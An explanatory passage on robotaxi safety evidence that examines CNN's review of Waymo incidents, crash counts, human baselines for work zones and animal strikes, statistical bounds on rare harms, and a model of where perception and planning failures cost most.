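To document such failures, CNN reporters in 2026 reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents. SFist's account mentions Waymo cars that allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews and drove into floods. HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish summary, adds incidents involving red lights, oncoming lanes and active crime scenes.

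Waymo replied that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, nearly all of them uneventful. That is probably true, but CNN's count can't show how small the fraction is, because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded. If CNN had found 500 incidents in a year in which Waymo provided 26 million rides, the rate would be one in 52,000 rides. A person who drives twice a day would take about 71 years to make that many trips. But if only one incident in 20 left a record that CNN could find, the true rate would be one in 2,600, or about one every three and a half years for the same driver.

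Comparable data on human drivers is missing too. A human driver who stops in front of a fire engine seldom makes the news, but people film a robotaxi that does it. CNN's review is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes Waymo's cars make, and it supports Koopman's remark in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the technology "struggles to know when it’s in a novel situation". The review doesn't show that such mistakes are becoming more common, and a Waymo spokeswoman told The Star that the rate of unusual incidents was falling.

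Crash counts are misleading in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Waymo was also putting more cars on the road, so the rise alone doesn't show that its cars became more dangerous. More than 80% of this year's crashes caused no apparent injuries.

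CNN also analysed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported between January 2025 and April 2026. Waymo didn't seem to be at fault in most of them, and in the crashes where it did, nobody had an injury classed as serious. Overall, CNN found hundreds of alarming mistakes but very little serious harm from them. Either the mistakes are less dangerous than they look, or Waymo has been lucky about what was in its cars' path.

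### How a good average can hide one bad scene

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so much lower than human drivers' unless its cars could handle many of the difficult situations that people handle. This argument is strong for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much weaker for rare ones.

Suppose a fraction s of a fleet's miles run through roadworks. Let a be its crash rate elsewhere and b its crash rate in roadworks, both as multiples of the human rate, and assume for simplicity that people crash equally often in both places. The fleet's overall rate, compared with that of human drivers, is

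(1 − s)a + sb

If roadworks make up 1% of the miles, and self-driving cars crash at a tenth of the human rate elsewhere but ten times the human rate in roadworks, their overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2 times the human rate. The company could truthfully report 80% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though its cars were ten times as dangerous to road workers.

These numbers are invented, and nothing in the record suggests that Waymo's cars are that bad near roadworks. On average, everyone else in the example would still be much safer. But the workers, who didn't choose to ride in the car, would bear the extra risk.

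### Human baselines for roadworks and animals

Researchers need the human rate for a particular scene to tell whether a robotaxi does worse than people there. For roadworks, Sahu and colleagues cite the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of about one work-zone death for every 4 billion miles driven in the United States, and its count of 891 such deaths in 2022. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, or one work-zone death per 3.6 billion miles, which roughly matches the estimate.

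Those are miles driven on all roads, and only a small part of them ran through work zones, so the death rate per mile inside a work zone must be far higher. Of the dead, 742 were drivers or passengers and 145 were pedestrians or cyclists. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the danger that worried California's regulators, a car driving into a closed lane where people are working. Crash records don't include human drivers who enter a closed lane and hit nothing, so there is no good human baseline for Waymo's incursions.

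Collisions with animals are less well documented. The insurer State Farm has estimated that American drivers make about 1.8 million claims a year after hitting animals, or roughly 0.6 per million miles. Waymo's cars have had at least 17 known collisions with animals, or about 0.06 per million miles. Most of the insurance claims involve deer, which are uncommon on the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving, and a driver who kills a cat seldom has any damage to claim for. The tenfold difference therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at avoiding pets.

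### Why the rarest harms stay unproven

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars have driven there. But cars no safer than human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of driving that far without one.

In general, if harmful events happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−λN). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

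e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/N

For Atlanta, 3/N is 0.35 crashes per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the clean record there is encouraging but doesn't yet prove that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in that city.

Deaths in roadworks are far rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet causes fewer than one per 4 billion miles, a company would need

N = 3 × 4 billion = 12 billion miles

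without a single such death. Waymo has driven about 2% of that. Quartz (2026) gave its total as over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it was adding about 50 million a quarter, and at that pace it would need nearly 60 more years. A larger fleet would get there sooner. But one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 19 billion miles, and each big change to the software would raise doubts about whether the older miles still counted.

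There is little evidence even on deaths of every kind. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Two happened before the end of June 2026. One was a collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco, and in the other, in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. If there were no others by then, the rate is about 0.7 per 100 million miles, roughly half the national figure of 1.34. But the 95% upper bound is 2.3, so the true rate could be higher than the human one. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths and does not report them separately.

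Measuring a low rate of work-zone deaths precisely would take centuries of driving at the present pace, but a company can test for incursions, which are more common, with only about a thousand lane closures. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who advises governments on automated vehicles, described the incidents in CNN's review as early warning signs, and for work zones they may be the only warning that comes in time to be useful.

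### Where a missed hazard costs most

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to study where failures would do the most damage. Their simulated car is in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is going faster or slower than about 34 mph, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They took the rates at which the car moves between these states from recordings of human drivers, but assumed how often its perception software would overlook a hazard.

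For the same chance of overlooking a hazard, fast driving between intersections led to the most serious accidents, followed by fast driving through intersections. If the software overlooked one hazard in 1,000 everywhere, the car had about a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving. The researchers recommend that developers first improve perception for fast driving on open stretches of road, such as motorways.

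Planning failures did even more harm. In the worst case the researchers tried, a car that detected every hazard but sometimes responded wrongly had a 1.2% chance of a serious accident over the same period. They describe this risk as two orders of magnitude higher than the risk from overlooked hazards, but by their own figures it is about 12 times higher. The ranking also depends on failure rates that they chose rather than measured.

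The recordings went up to only 80 km/h (50 mph), so applying the result to American freeways is a guess, though a plausible one because stopping distance grows quickly with speed. If the guess is right, overlooked hazards do the most harm on the roads that Waymo's safety comparison leaves out. But the model can't estimate the risk from the freeway incursions, because it includes only hazards that require braking, and an empty closed lane doesn't require it.
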